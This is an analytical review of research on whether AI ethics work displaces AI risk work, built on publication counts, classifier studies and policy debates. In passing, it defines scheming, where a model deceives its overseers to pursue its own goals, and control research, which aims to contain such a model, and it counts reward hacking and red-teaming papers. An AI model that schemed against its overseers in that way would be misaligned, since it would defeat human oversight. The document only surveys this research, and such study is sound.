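
Swoboda and colleagues think tech executives dominate policy debates because they are rich and powerful, as tobacco and energy executives were, and note that those industries usually played down risks. Kayser-Bril instead concludes from the same history that AI companies have found a new strategy. Swoboda and colleagues reply that this strategy would be dangerous for the companies, since frightened politicians are likely to regulate more. Neither side cites company documents that would show what executives intended.

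Their main example of a politician is Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. This evidence is weaker now, as Silva and Oduro cite 2025 announcements by the governors of California and New York as signs that policy has moved towards catastrophic risk.

Swoboda and colleagues judge the distraction argument "largely unsupported", partly because attention to present harms has held steady or grown. This trend makes a collapse of interest in ethics implausible, but attention to present harms might have grown faster without the talk of extinction. They also concede that some distraction is possible. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to clean toxic material out of training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this does little good. Co-author Risto Uuk works at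 the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the paper does not come from a neutral party.

### What a fixed pool would imply

The distraction argument is about losses to ethics, but its second premise, that the pool of research attention is fixed, matters just as much to the claim that ethics displaces risk research. If the pool is fixed, growth in ethics also comes at the expense of risk research.

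Evidence against a fixed pool of attention weakens both accusations. If the warnings of 2023 brought new attention to risk without taking any from ethics, we could no longer assume that growth in ethics must reduce attention to risk. Displacement could still run in only one direction. A warning about extinction may attract people who had never thought about AI, whereas a paper on fair lending may mostly compete for readers who already work on AI. Ethics would then draw some attention away from risk, while risk drew little from ethics, which is the reverse of the asymmetry that Richards and colleagues assert.

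## The view that the two fields do not compete with each other

Many researchers doubt that either field grows at the other's expense. Some think that AI ethics and AI risk research already help each other, or would if their researchers talked to each other more. Others think that both fields are losing out to work on making AI more capable and to the commercial pressure that comes with it.

### Separate fields or connected ones

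In a post for the Future of Life Institute (2018), Viktoriya Krakovna, who helped found the institute, wrote that funding for immediate and longer-term safety work was not a fixed pie but "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". She thought the two kinds of work also attracted different people, since people who care mainly about social justice will probably study algorithmic bias, and those who care mainly about the long-term future will probably study superintelligence. If so, few of the people who join ethics would otherwise have worked on risk, and the displacement rate is close to zero. Krakovna added that the "brain drain" into advanced AI safety had been negligible, but that field was still too small to have drawn many people from anywhere.

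Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that the two sets of issues are connected. In their view, people worried about the long term should care about today's research directions, policies and collaborations, which could significantly affect long-term outcomes. Forecasting and contingency planning by that group could in turn be useful to people worried about the present. A regulator that learns to audit hiring software, for instance, might later have the staff and legal powers to audit a dangerous model.

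These two arguments reach similar conclusions from nearly opposite premises, since Krakovna's works best if the fields have little in common and Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's works best if they have a lot. Both could be right about different resources, for example if the fields have separate funders but overlapping policies. But anyone who relies on both should say which resource each applies to, because fields with a lot in common are also more likely to compete for the same people.

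Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, questioned the division into two camps. They found that writers used "near-term" and "long-term" to mark four separate differences, all matters of degree: how advanced the AI systems are, how far into the future their effects reach, how certain the problem is, and how extreme the harm could be. A study of whether today's biased algorithms could make inequality irreversible, for example, is about current systems but very long-term effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone, who mostly work on such questions themselves, think the binary distinction may have led researchers to neglect them. If they are right, the division has displaced some of the research that lies between the camps, and a count of ethics papers and risk papers would not show this loss.

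Some of the apparent conflict also comes from misunderstanding. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not assume it was near. Clearing up such confusion would reduce the quarrelling, but researchers' time would still be limited, and a student would still have to choose a thesis topic. Prunkl and Whittlestone accept that there is some tension between working on the most extreme problems and the best understood ones.

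### Cooperation without agreement

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposed a way to cooperate on policy without settling these disagreements. It used an idea from constitutional law, the incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. Such agreements helped make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. They suit cases where action is urgent and nobody expects to resolve the underlying dispute soon.

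Stix and Maas suggest four areas of AI policy: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, rules on military AI, protection of public debate from disinformation, and limits on surveillance and manipulation. One person may want those limits to restrain companies that profit from personal data, while another fears that some future generation could use the same tools to make its values permanent. Both can support the same law. A minister who works on that law is addressing both ethics and risk, so limited time doesn't force a choice between them.

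They also describe how both fields could lose. If ethics and risk researchers treat policymakers' attention as zero-sum and quarrel in public, policymakers may see both as interest groups and take neither very seriously. In Häggström's model, the whole pool would shrink. The quarrel could cause this loss even if no ethics project had ever taken a grant from a risk project.

Stix and Maas draw their evidence from the history of other technologies. Nanotechnology researchers fell out publicly in the early 2000s, and Stix and Maas think they missed a chance to get politicians interested in responsible development. Biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 set shared standards for recombinant DNA, and scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty on them. Three cases are too few to show how often a united front works. The missile scientists also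 maintained strong agreement on concrete policy goals, which ethics and risk researchers would first have to reach.

Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement may break down when AI changes in ways its parties never discussed. The parties may also settle on something as vague as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything and discourages further debate.

After the public statement on extinction, Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommended applying companies' risk management methods to AI. A company rates each risk by its likelihood and impact, then decides whether to tolerate it, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. As an example, they tentatively rated runaway AI as low in likelihood and very high in impact, and discrimination by AI as extremely high in likelihood and lower in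 impact. A company can manage both kinds of risk, as when a chemical company prepares for spills and also for long-term changes that threaten its whole business. Sætra and Danaher also distinguished the size of a risk from the political effects of talking about it.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that taking one risk seriously means dismissing the other, but a weaker one to the claim of crowding out, because risk management largely means dividing limited resources. Money the chemical company spends on spill barriers is not available for redesigning its plants. Sætra and Danaher leave open whether regulators' attention is scarce and hope the two sides can work it out by discussion, though they doubt that every critic would join in. The linguist Emily Bender, for example, has said that people worried about existential risk are "not natural allies" of those concerned with present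 harms.

### Worries as complements

Concern about one problem with AI may often increase concern about others, much as demand for printers raises demand for ink. Someone who learns that a hiring program discriminates has a new reason to distrust the companies that build AI, and may find it easier to believe that those companies could lose control of a more powerful system. Most remedies don't conflict either. For example, a rule that makes companies report serious failures helps both people who study bias and people who study deception. On this view, we should presume that neither field distracts from the other until someone points to a specific conflict.

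The two fields do conflict in specific ways, beyond competing for fixed budgets. Some fixes for current systems will stop working on more capable ones, so effort spent on those fixes does little to reduce severe risks. Political opponents also tend to attack the weakest item on a list of worries and ignore the rest, so adding a worry can weaken the case for all of them.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan once accepted the distraction argument but said in 2025 that he had been wrong. He thinks the argument is mistaken about advocacy groups as well as about individual opinion. In his view, the ethics and safety coalitions have often benefited from each other since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, even though they have generally been unwilling to work together.

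However, one worry may reinforce the other without the reverse being true. Narayanan was responding to Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on distraction from present harms, and news about present harms could still distract people from catastrophe. A person who comes to think of bias as the main problem with AI may conclude that companies can safely build a superintelligence as long as it is unbiased.

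### How often papers engage with the other field

If the fields helped each other through shared ideas, some of that help should be visible in their papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined 3,555 papers retrieved by July 2025. The ethics half consists of all 1,775 papers from the FAccT and AIES conferences since 2018. For the safety half, they started from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed papers and added papers and preprints from 35 labs and individual researchers, for a total of 1,780. The halves are almost equal because of how the researchers built them, so they don't measure the relative size of the fields.

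A language model, GPT-6 Luna, then gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly a paper deals with the other field's positions, from never mentioning the field to making it the central topic. The integration score measures how far a paper combines both fields' concerns in one framework. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated scores of 1 and 2 as low and 3 and 4 as high, so the two scores together give four modes of engagement. They left out 19 papers that had no full text online.

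| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

A confrontational paper might argue that the focus on future existential threats hides the harm that AI already does. A bridging paper might use reward modelling, a safety method that trains a system on people's preferences, to ask whose preferences the system should follow. But 95.4% of all the papers are disengaged, and 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field.

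The classification is uncertain for individual papers. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then read the model's reasons where they had disagreed with it and changed their scores when persuaded, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62. These higher figures are weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than they appear, because the revised scores were not independent of the model.

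The check included a random sample of only 100 disengaged papers. If the model wrongly placed 2% of papers in that group, it missed about 67 papers, more than all the bridging papers it found. The main result would still hold, because more than 93% of papers would remain disengaged.

### Peaceful coexistence or mutual neglect

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but a low score doesn't show a refusal. A paper that proves a theorem about fairness gets low scores by staying on its subject. Most papers in any science ignore most neighbouring fields. Without the same measurement for another pair of fields, it is hard to tell whether 95.4% is unusually high.

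Only 32 papers in the collection attack the other field's framing without trying to integrate its concerns, which is some evidence that the two fields coexist peacefully. The public fights of 2023 are thus nearly absent from this literature. However, the collection leaves out social media and the online forums where many risk researchers write, and the tone there may be more hostile.

The evidence of neglect comes from particular topics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite findings that some methods for reducing toxic speech in language models biased the models against marginalised groups, and a proof that it is harder to make a learning system both robust and private than to achieve either alone. A safeguard for one purpose can therefore undermine another, and researchers ought to study how safeguards interact. Yet the 59 bridging papers are mostly about values and governance. None of them deals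 with robustness to attack, which about a fifth of the disengaged papers address, and only six consider whether AI systems that are safe individually could be dangerous together.

Each description is probably true of some topics. Nobody loses much if a researcher on fair lending ignores research on how robots explore unfamiliar rooms. But when two safeguards interfere with each other, researchers who study them separately may miss the problem.

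We cannot tell from either description whether ethics research crowds out risk research. A disengaged ethics paper may have used a grant that would otherwise have paid for a risk paper, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study funding or zero-sum conflicts. A disengaged paper can also have benefited from the other field. Under their scoring rules, a fairness paper that borrows a safety technique only as a method still has low integration.

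Most safety papers never refer to ethics, which makes it less likely that ethics papers lead to many more risk papers by supplying ideas. Ethics work could still help risk research in other ways, such as by attracting public interest or money to the study of harm from AI.

### Losing to a common competitor

In the second version of the view, AI companies' commercial priorities threaten ethics and risk research more than the two fields threaten each other. The main evidence is two studies of what companies publish.

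In *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) looked for papers on responsible AI, meaning the study of AI's ethical and social implications. They collected 679,919 papers on all subjects from 1,771 firms that held at least one US AI patent, and more than five million papers from 100 leading universities. The papers date from 2010 to 2022. The researchers used a machine-learning classifier to identify those on responsible AI, and it correctly classified 92.4% of the 500 papers they checked by hand. A keyword search and a separate language model produced similar patterns.

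Of the 519 firms that had published AI research, 34.5% had published at least one responsible AI paper. Between 2018 and 2022, the share of papers with an industry author rose from 29% to 37% at ten leading AI conferences but stayed between about 20% and 23% at three responsible AI conferences. Patents cited 88 of the firms' responsible AI papers, compared with 7,532 of their conventional AI papers.

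The patent figures are less dramatic than they seem, because firms had written far fewer responsible AI papers to cite and a paper on accountability rarely leads to something a company can patent. Half of the 50 most cited papers at the three responsible AI conferences had an industry author, so firms did take part in the field. The number of papers can also grow while their share stays flat.

The bigger problem for the common-competitor argument is that this study is mostly about ethics. Ahmed and colleagues trained their classifier on papers from FAccT, AIES and a similar conference and counted only peer-reviewed work, so they would have missed much of the research on AI risk. Their data also end in 2022, before the boom that followed ChatGPT.

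Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) cover both fields and a later period in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used keywords and a language model to identify 1,178 on "safety and reliability", a broad label that includes alignment, bias, privacy and governance. They then sorted these into eight categories and divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

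Strauss and colleagues found that company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release, and left ethics and bias largely to academics. Papers on high-risk areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion made up only 4% of company papers and 6% of academic papers, even though universities are under less pressure to sell products. They point out that academics can't easily study released products because companies keep the data, which may explain why the academic share is not much higher.

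Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers, compared with 12% of the universities', so the figures don't show companies neglecting both fields. Some of this work may be product development, because the alignment category includes making systems more helpful as well as studying deception and power-seeking. For example, training a chatbot to follow instructions counts as alignment and also makes the chatbot easier to sell.

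Strauss and colleagues blame the pattern on both commercial incentives and "x-risk" ideology, by which they mean a philosophy that puts speculative future dangers ahead of immediate ones. If worry about extinction moved company researchers from bias to alignment, then risk research displaced ethics research, as the distraction argument claims. Either cause would increase the number of alignment papers, so that number can't distinguish between them. But people who fear loss of control care a great deal about research on the safety of autonomous AI agents, and Strauss and colleagues found very little of it at the companies, which counts somewhat against the ideological explanation.

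Commercial pressure can also reduce what companies publish in both fields. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence of a broad decline in published AI research between 2023 and 2024. It was particularly steep at Google DeepMind, which may have been holding back results for competitive reasons. Companies can continue research without publishing it, so a drop in papers doesn't necessarily mean a drop in research.

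### Shared topics and shared losses

Shared topics don't prove that the fields benefit each other. For example, ethics and safety researchers both study what happens when a system meets data unlike its training data, but ethics researchers ask whether the system stays fair, while safety researchers ask whether it keeps working. An answer to the first question may not help with the second. Overlap can even increase competition, because both kinds of team can try to hire the same interpretability experts.

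Two fields can both lose researchers to a third and still compete for those who remain. A company might have 1,000 researchers, of whom 60 work on ethics, 40 on risk and 900 on making its models more capable. If it moved half of the ethics researchers and half of the risk researchers to capabilities, 30 would be left on ethics and 20 on risk, and the two fields could still compete for those 50.

Whether the two teams also compete with each other depends on where the next ethics researcher comes from. If the company picks someone at random from the 970 people outside the ethics team, the chance of picking a risk researcher is 20 in 970, so the displacement rate is about 0.02. If the company has capped the two teams at 50 people in total, each new ethics researcher means one fewer person on the risk team, and the rate is 1. News that a company has shrunk both teams is consistent with either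 case. Under a cap, the earlier cuts make the competition harsher, because one person is now 5% of the risk team, up from 2.5% before the cuts.

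## What publication counts show from 2000 to 2025

If AI ethics and AI risk research drew on a fixed pool of researchers, one field would publish less whenever the other published more. Publication counts can test that prediction, but they can't show how much either field would have published without the other.

### Counts up to 2019

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) produced the longest series. For their paper *AI safety*, they searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for papers from 1985 to 2019. They wrote a separate query for each topic and adjusted it until about 90% of sampled results were relevant.

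Juric and colleagues found that the number of AI ethics papers increased steadily from 2003 and much faster from 2010. Policy papers were scarce until 2018. Technical safety research grew over the same years, mostly because of work on interpretability and explainability. Research on value alignment and adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs altered to fool a system) also grew strongly. A few topics close to loss of control stayed small, including reward hacking and interruptibility (whether people can safely stop a running system). Juric and colleagues suggest that some organisations may have kept such work private. MIRI, for example, had decided for security reasons not to publish most of its research.

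Ethics and technical safety therefore rose together, but Juric and colleagues separated the two in an unusual way. Their ethics query also included papers that mentioned "friendly AI", superintelligence together with risk, or existential risk together with AI, so a new paper about extinction could raise the ethics total. They counted fairness and privacy as technical safety, which means a new paper about biased lending could raise the safety total.

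The technical total is also very broad, since a paper could be included just for containing the words "explainable" and "machine learning". Common keywords in the collection include decision trees (1,017 papers) and fuzzy systems (929), and the technical journal with the most papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*. Many of these authors probably just wanted engineers to be able to follow a program's results.

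The small topics, such as interruptibility, are more informative about AI risk research because few people study interruptibility for any other reason. Hardly any of this work existed when ethics research began growing quickly, so ethics research can't have reduced it. Ethics research could still have kept it from growing, and the publication counts can't rule this out.

### Ten conferences from 2020 to 2025

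Silva and Oduro give a cleaner comparison because they treat ethics and safety as separate classes. They collected 69,290 main-track papers, excluding workshop papers and demonstrations, from four conferences on machine learning, three on language processing and three on ethics and society.

Silva and Oduro used a language model to sort papers by title and abstract into four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. They instructed it to choose ethics or safety when in doubt, since they could remove a wrongly kept paper later but could not recover a lost one. This left 8,374 papers. They then used a second version of the model, with longer instructions, to reassess those papers and rate how central ethics or safety was to each. Dropping the papers that treated it as a side note left 4,226 on ethics and 2,182 on safety.

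Their ethics and safety classes roughly match the usual division between AI ethics and technical AI risk research. General improvements in reliability count as neither.

To check the labels, the researchers ran a model from a different family on samples of the papers. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper in 98% of cases (0.89 after correcting for chance). They agreed much less on whether the concern was central (0.46), but one of the researchers judged those disagreements and sided with the original model in 29 of 34 cases. The exact totals are therefore uncertain, but the trend is much less uncertain because the counts from before the second reading follow the same curve.

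| | 2020 | 2021–22 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 6,946 | 16,935 | 10,736 | 14,513 | 20,160 |
| Safety papers | 34 | 126 | 160 | 580 | 1,282 |
| Safety share | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |

Ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and stayed between about 5% and 7% of all papers. Their number was still increasing at the end of the period, since there were at most about 1,020 in 2024 (7% of that year's papers).

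A separate count found nearly the same rise in safety papers. For a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, researchers had a language model classify all 55,794 papers that three of the machine-learning conferences accepted since 2019. Safety papers went from 9 in 2019 (0.3%) to 101 in 2023 (1.5%), 370 in 2024 (4.2%) and 744 in 2025 (6.1%). In 2026, two of the three conferences already had 999 (8.3%). The two counts use similar models and definitions, so they may share some errors.

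### Where the growth came from

Silva and Oduro's totals for the first and last years show how the shares changed.

| | Papers, 2020 | Share | Papers, 2025 | Share | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 34 | 0.5% | 1,282 | 6.4% | +5.9 |
| Ethics | 318 | 4.6% | 1,213 | 6.0% | +1.4 |
| Everything else | 6,594 | 94.9% | 17,665 | 87.6% | −7.3 |

Ethics and safety both gained share from the rest of AI research. Ethics grew by a factor of 3.8 and safety by a factor of 38, while the rest grew by a factor of 2.7. If ethics and safety had been dividing a constant share of conference papers, ethics would have had to lose the 5.9 percentage points that safety gained, but its entire share in 2020 was smaller than that.

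However, shares show only net changes. If 100 ethics researchers moved to safety and 100 machine-learning researchers replaced them, the table would look the same as if 100 machine-learning researchers had gone straight into safety.

The LessWrong count gives some evidence about who the new safety authors are. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers the researchers could check had one. Most of the growth therefore came from outside the established safety community, as we would expect if machine-learning researchers were taking up the subject. But some newcomers could have come from ethics, and the researchers didn't trace authors' earlier work.

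Silva and Oduro's method also creates a slight trade-off between the ethics and safety counts, because it assigns each paper to only one class. A paper about racial bias in alignment training adds to one total or the other, not both. Their "everything else" class also includes reliability and explainability, which other researchers count as safety. Using a broader definition, Roytburg and Miller found almost equal totals of 2,874 safety papers and 2,959 ethics papers.

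The totals are still consistent with a good deal of displacement. If ethics had kept its 2020 share of 4.6%, it would have had about 920 papers in 2025, or 290 fewer than it did. If each of those 290 papers displaced one safety paper, there would otherwise have been 1,572 safety papers in 2025 instead of 1,282. Displacement would then have reduced safety output that year by 18%, even though the number of safety papers still grew 38-fold.

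### The general conferences

The three ethics conferences publish very little safety research, so competition for space should be easier to see at the seven general conferences. Those seven published more than 97% of the safety papers and about two thirds of the ethics papers. The proportion of ethics papers published there rose over the period.

In 2025 the general conferences published 1,255 safety papers (6.4%) and 836 ethics papers (4.2%). Silva and Oduro describe the ethics share as having fallen to that level, but this is weak evidence that safety displaced ethics, because the share fell from a peak in the middle of the period. In 2020 the ethics conferences published only 138 papers, so at least 180 of that year's 318 ethics papers must have appeared at the general conferences. The number was probably about 200, or 3% of the papers there. Similar estimates put the ethics share at about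 5% in 2023 and 2024. It averaged 4.1% over 2020 to 2024, slightly less than in 2025.

The number of ethics papers at these conferences probably rose in 2025, from around 700 to 836. But their share of all accepted papers fell, because the conferences accepted 39% more papers than the year before.

This late dip fits the distraction argument better than anything else in the data. If ethics had kept a 5% share, the general conferences would have published about 150 more ethics papers in 2025. There were also about 470 more safety papers than there would have been if safety had kept its 2024 share. If safety's extra growth caused the whole ethics shortfall, each extra safety paper displaced about 0.3 ethics papers. This estimate is probably too high, because it attributes the entire dip to safety and assumes that ethics would otherwise have stayed at its peak. The dip also covers only one year.

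AI safety's share of papers more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, when AI ethics was at or near its peak. If ethics displaced risk research, safety would do worse when ethics does well, so these publication counts are not evidence of displacement.

Silva and Oduro mainly asked whether research on harm to Black people had kept up with the growth of safety research. Papers focused on race rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025 and remained between 5% and 7% of ethics papers. More than half appeared at the three ethics conferences. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities in its abstract. The growth of safety research does not seem to have reduced research on harm to Black people, but safety researchers added almost nothing to it, which weakens the hope that each field will do some of the other's work.

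### What the safety papers are about

The rise in safety papers matters less for AI risk if most of them have little to do with severe harm. Silva and Oduro assigned each safety paper one main topic.

| Main topic | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 | 5.8% |
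| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5.2% |
| Control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biorisk | 28 | 1.3% |
| Other topics | 209 | 9.6% |

Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find out what makes it misbehave) and alignment training (training a model to behave as intended) account for 72% of the papers. The 28 papers near the bottom of the table are about the dangers people usually have in mind when they worry about catastrophe. They include work on scheming, in which a model deceives its overseers to pursue its own goals, and on control, which aims to keep a model from doing damage even if it tries to. Only one paper was mainly about biological risk.

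Counting only those 28 papers as work on AI risk is too strict, and makes the field look almost absent from these conferences. A method for reading a model's internal states might be the best way to catch a deceptive one, and red-teaming can reveal that a chatbot will help someone build a weapon. But counting all 2,182 is too generous. Silva and Oduro count interpretability as safety when it gives general insight into how models reason, even if the model is a toy, and red-teaming can also mean getting a chatbot to write insults. Silva and Oduro found no mention of any harm in 37% of the safety abstracts.

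The LessWrong count includes more papers on the same four dangers, 101 out of 2,328, partly because it covers 2026, when the field was larger. Labels for narrow topics also seem to depend heavily on the instructions the model receives. Both counts miss preprints and blog posts, where much safety research appears. Someone who discovers how a model could help make a pathogen also has good reasons not to present it at a conference. Twenty-eight is therefore a poor estimate of the amount of work on these dangers.

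The mix of topics has also changed. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason and choose, went from six papers in 2020 to about eight in 2025, but its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6% as the field grew. Interpretability and related work on understanding models grew from 19 papers to more than 400, while its share fell from 56% to 33%. Research on attacking and constraining language models grew fastest.

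The spread of chatbots is a more plausible reason for this shift than attention to ethics, since it gave researchers a new kind of system to attack and companies a commercial reason to fix it. If ethics had caused some of the shift by drawing safety researchers away from catastrophe and towards harms to people today, safety papers should have become more like ethics papers, but they did not. About 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups in both 2020–22 and 2023–25, and fewer than 9% used the vocabulary of ethics.

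### Responsible AI papers

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses keywords to count papers on responsible AI at six conferences. The label covers most of ethics and much of safety. The count was 329 in 2019, 489 in 2020, 644 in 2021, 696 in 2022, 992 in 2023, 1,278 in 2024 and 1,521 in 2025. The report also divides the papers into four subjects, and a paper can belong to more than one.

| Subject | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
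|---|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | 276 | 521 | 641 |
| Fairness and bias | 212 | 408 | 462 |
| Transparency and explainability | 393 | 355 | 405 |
| Privacy and data governance | 213 | 186 | 248 |

Papers on security and safety increased by 89% in 2024, and papers on fairness and bias increased by 92%. We would not expect both counts to nearly double if the two subjects were competing for the same few researchers. A common cause, such as the arrival of capable chatbots, would better explain the growth. However, "security and safety" is broader than AI risk and includes protecting ordinary systems from cyberattacks.

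Stanford HAI also found that responsible AI made up about 8% of the papers at each of the four general conferences in 2025, a share it describes as flat since 2019. A fixed pool would produce a constant share, so this is the best support for a fixed pool in any of the counts. The flat share conflicts with Silva and Oduro's finding that ethics and safety together grew much faster than the conferences did. The methods may explain the conflict, since a keyword list can miss papers that use newer terms.

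Between 2023 and 2025, safety and fairness both grew as a share of responsible AI research, while transparency and privacy shrank. Privacy is usually considered an ethics subject, so one part of ethics gained share alongside safety while another lost share. Even if the flat share is right, these changes don't match what the crowding-out argument predicts, and they make it hard to conclude that ethics generally grows at safety's expense.

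### Who writes about society

In *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025) studied who does this kind of research, using 101,919 AI papers from a preprint server, dated 2014 to 2024. They trained a program to recognise sentences that express ethical values or social concerns, and inferred each author's discipline from that author's earlier publications.

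Teams made up only of computer scientists and engineers devoted an average of 7.8% of their sentences to societal concerns. The average was 20.9% for teams that included a social scientist or humanities scholar but nobody from the natural sciences or medicine. But the purely technical teams' share of all sentences about societal concerns rose from 49.0% in 2014 to 71.2% in 2024, while the share from those teams with social scientists or humanities scholars fell from 25.7% to 3.8%.

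This matters for displacement because AI risk research is most likely to lose people with the technical training to do either kind of work. If such people now write most of the ethics papers too, the displacement rate could rise even while both fields grow. But Markus and colleagues put ethics, safety, medical applications and misinformation in a single category, so the new technical authors may be working on any of these.

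They found no clear trend in the share of AI research about social concerns overall. The fast growth in safety research that Silva and Oduro reported is compatible with this, since safety was a tiny part of that broad category for most of the decade.

### Which accounts of displacement fit

The counts fit a growing pool of research much better than a fixed pool that ethics and safety divide between them. In Silva and Oduro's data, the two fields together rose from 352 papers to 2,495, and from 5.1% of all papers to 12.4%. These totals don't give a reliable displacement rate, because safety also grew for other reasons, including the success of chatbots and the warnings of 2023. Ethics gained 895 papers and safety gained 1,248, so the formula would give a rate of about −1.4, which would attribute all of safety's growth to ethics, at more than one safety paper for each added ethics paper.

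In 2024, safety publications rose sharply in all the counts, and fairness publications nearly doubled in Stanford HAI's. This timing fits the view that the fields grow together for common reasons. That view fits the leading AI companies less well, since Strauss and colleagues found that they leave research on bias largely to academics. Conference totals combine companies with universities, so ethics research can grow overall while losing out inside the companies.

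The trends are evidence against the claim that growing interest in ethics has left risk research stagnant or shrinking. A smaller effect is still possible, since safety research grew 38-fold but might have grown 45-fold without the rise in ethics. To detect a loss of that size, researchers would need to compare places where ethics research grew for unrelated reasons with similar places where it did not.

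The trends are also weak evidence about the narrowest topics. Only two papers on control appeared in six years, so a single researcher choosing to work on fairness instead could have greatly reduced the total, and publication counts would not show that choice.

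## How definitions and choice of sources change the counts

Two research teams sorted the same 4,317 conference papers into ethics, safety and other categories. They agreed on most of the ethics papers but disagreed on most of the safety papers.

### One set of papers, two classifications

Silva and Oduro looked up Roytburg and Miller's papers in their own data by title, conference and year. This table's rows are Roytburg and Miller's labels, and the percentages show how Silva and Oduro's first screening classified the same papers.

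| Roytburg and Miller's label | Papers | Ethics | Safety | Reliability and explainability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

The counts differ mainly because the two teams defined safety differently. Roytburg and Miller defined it as technical work to make advanced AI "robust, reliable, and behave as intended", including work on robustness, uncertainty and all explainability. Silva and Oduro reserved the word for work on highly capable systems and dangers such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control. Roytburg and Miller would therefore count a method that keeps an image classifier accurate in fog as safety research, while Silva and Oduro would count it as reliability research. Silva and Oduro also classified papers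 that used safety vocabulary in another sense, such as those on "conservative" reinforcement learning, as general machine learning.

These papers include 2,226 on safety and 2,091 on ethics under Roytburg and Miller's labels, with explainability counted as safety, but about 680 on safety and 1,940 on ethics under Silva and Oduro's. Ethics is therefore either about the same size as safety or nearly three times as large, depending on which labels are applied to the same papers.

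Of the 3,973 papers that Roytburg and Miller called ethics or safety, Silva and Oduro put only about 7% in the opposite field. The two teams mostly disagreed about how much ordinary technical work counts as safety. The size of the ethics field at these conferences is therefore fairly well established, while the size of the safety field depends heavily on the definition.

The narrower definition can also affect the trend. Silva and Oduro count attacks on image-recognition models as reliability research but attacks on large language models as safety research. They would therefore count someone who attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 as having entered AI safety, even though that person was still working on the same subject. Some of the 38-fold growth in safety papers probably came from such cases, but most of it can't have, because red-teaming and adversarial robustness together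 make up only a quarter of their safety papers.

A distinction drawn by Harding and Kirk-Giannini may help explain why careful researchers define AI safety so differently. They distinguish the manifest concept, the rule people think they follow when they use a term, from the operative concept, the rule that fits their actual use. They argue that safety researchers think of AI safety as preventing harm from AI in general, but in practice often leave out research on fairness. Silva and Oduro's definition is close to the operative concept, while the largest count of AI safety research uses a definition closer to the manifest one.

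### A safety category that includes fairness

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), publishes that count in its Research Almanac. ETO defines AI safety research as work that helps AI systems do what their makers intended in real use while causing little harm. The definition covers unwanted bias, explainability, robustness and alignment. It excludes most privacy research and arguments about what fairness should mean, and public policy research is less likely to qualify.

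The Georgetown researchers' broad definition of AI safety includes some AI ethics work and leaves out some AI risk research. It covers a paper on making a lending program satisfy a particular fairness criterion, but not a philosopher's argument for that criterion, and probably not a proposal for a treaty on superintelligence. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that the researchers chose the broad definition deliberately.

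ETO has published three sets of figures. The first two rows below come from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* and *Still a drop in the bucket*.

| Period | AI safety articles | Share of all AI research | Share with a US author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 2% | 40% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 2% | 30% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 3% | 21% |

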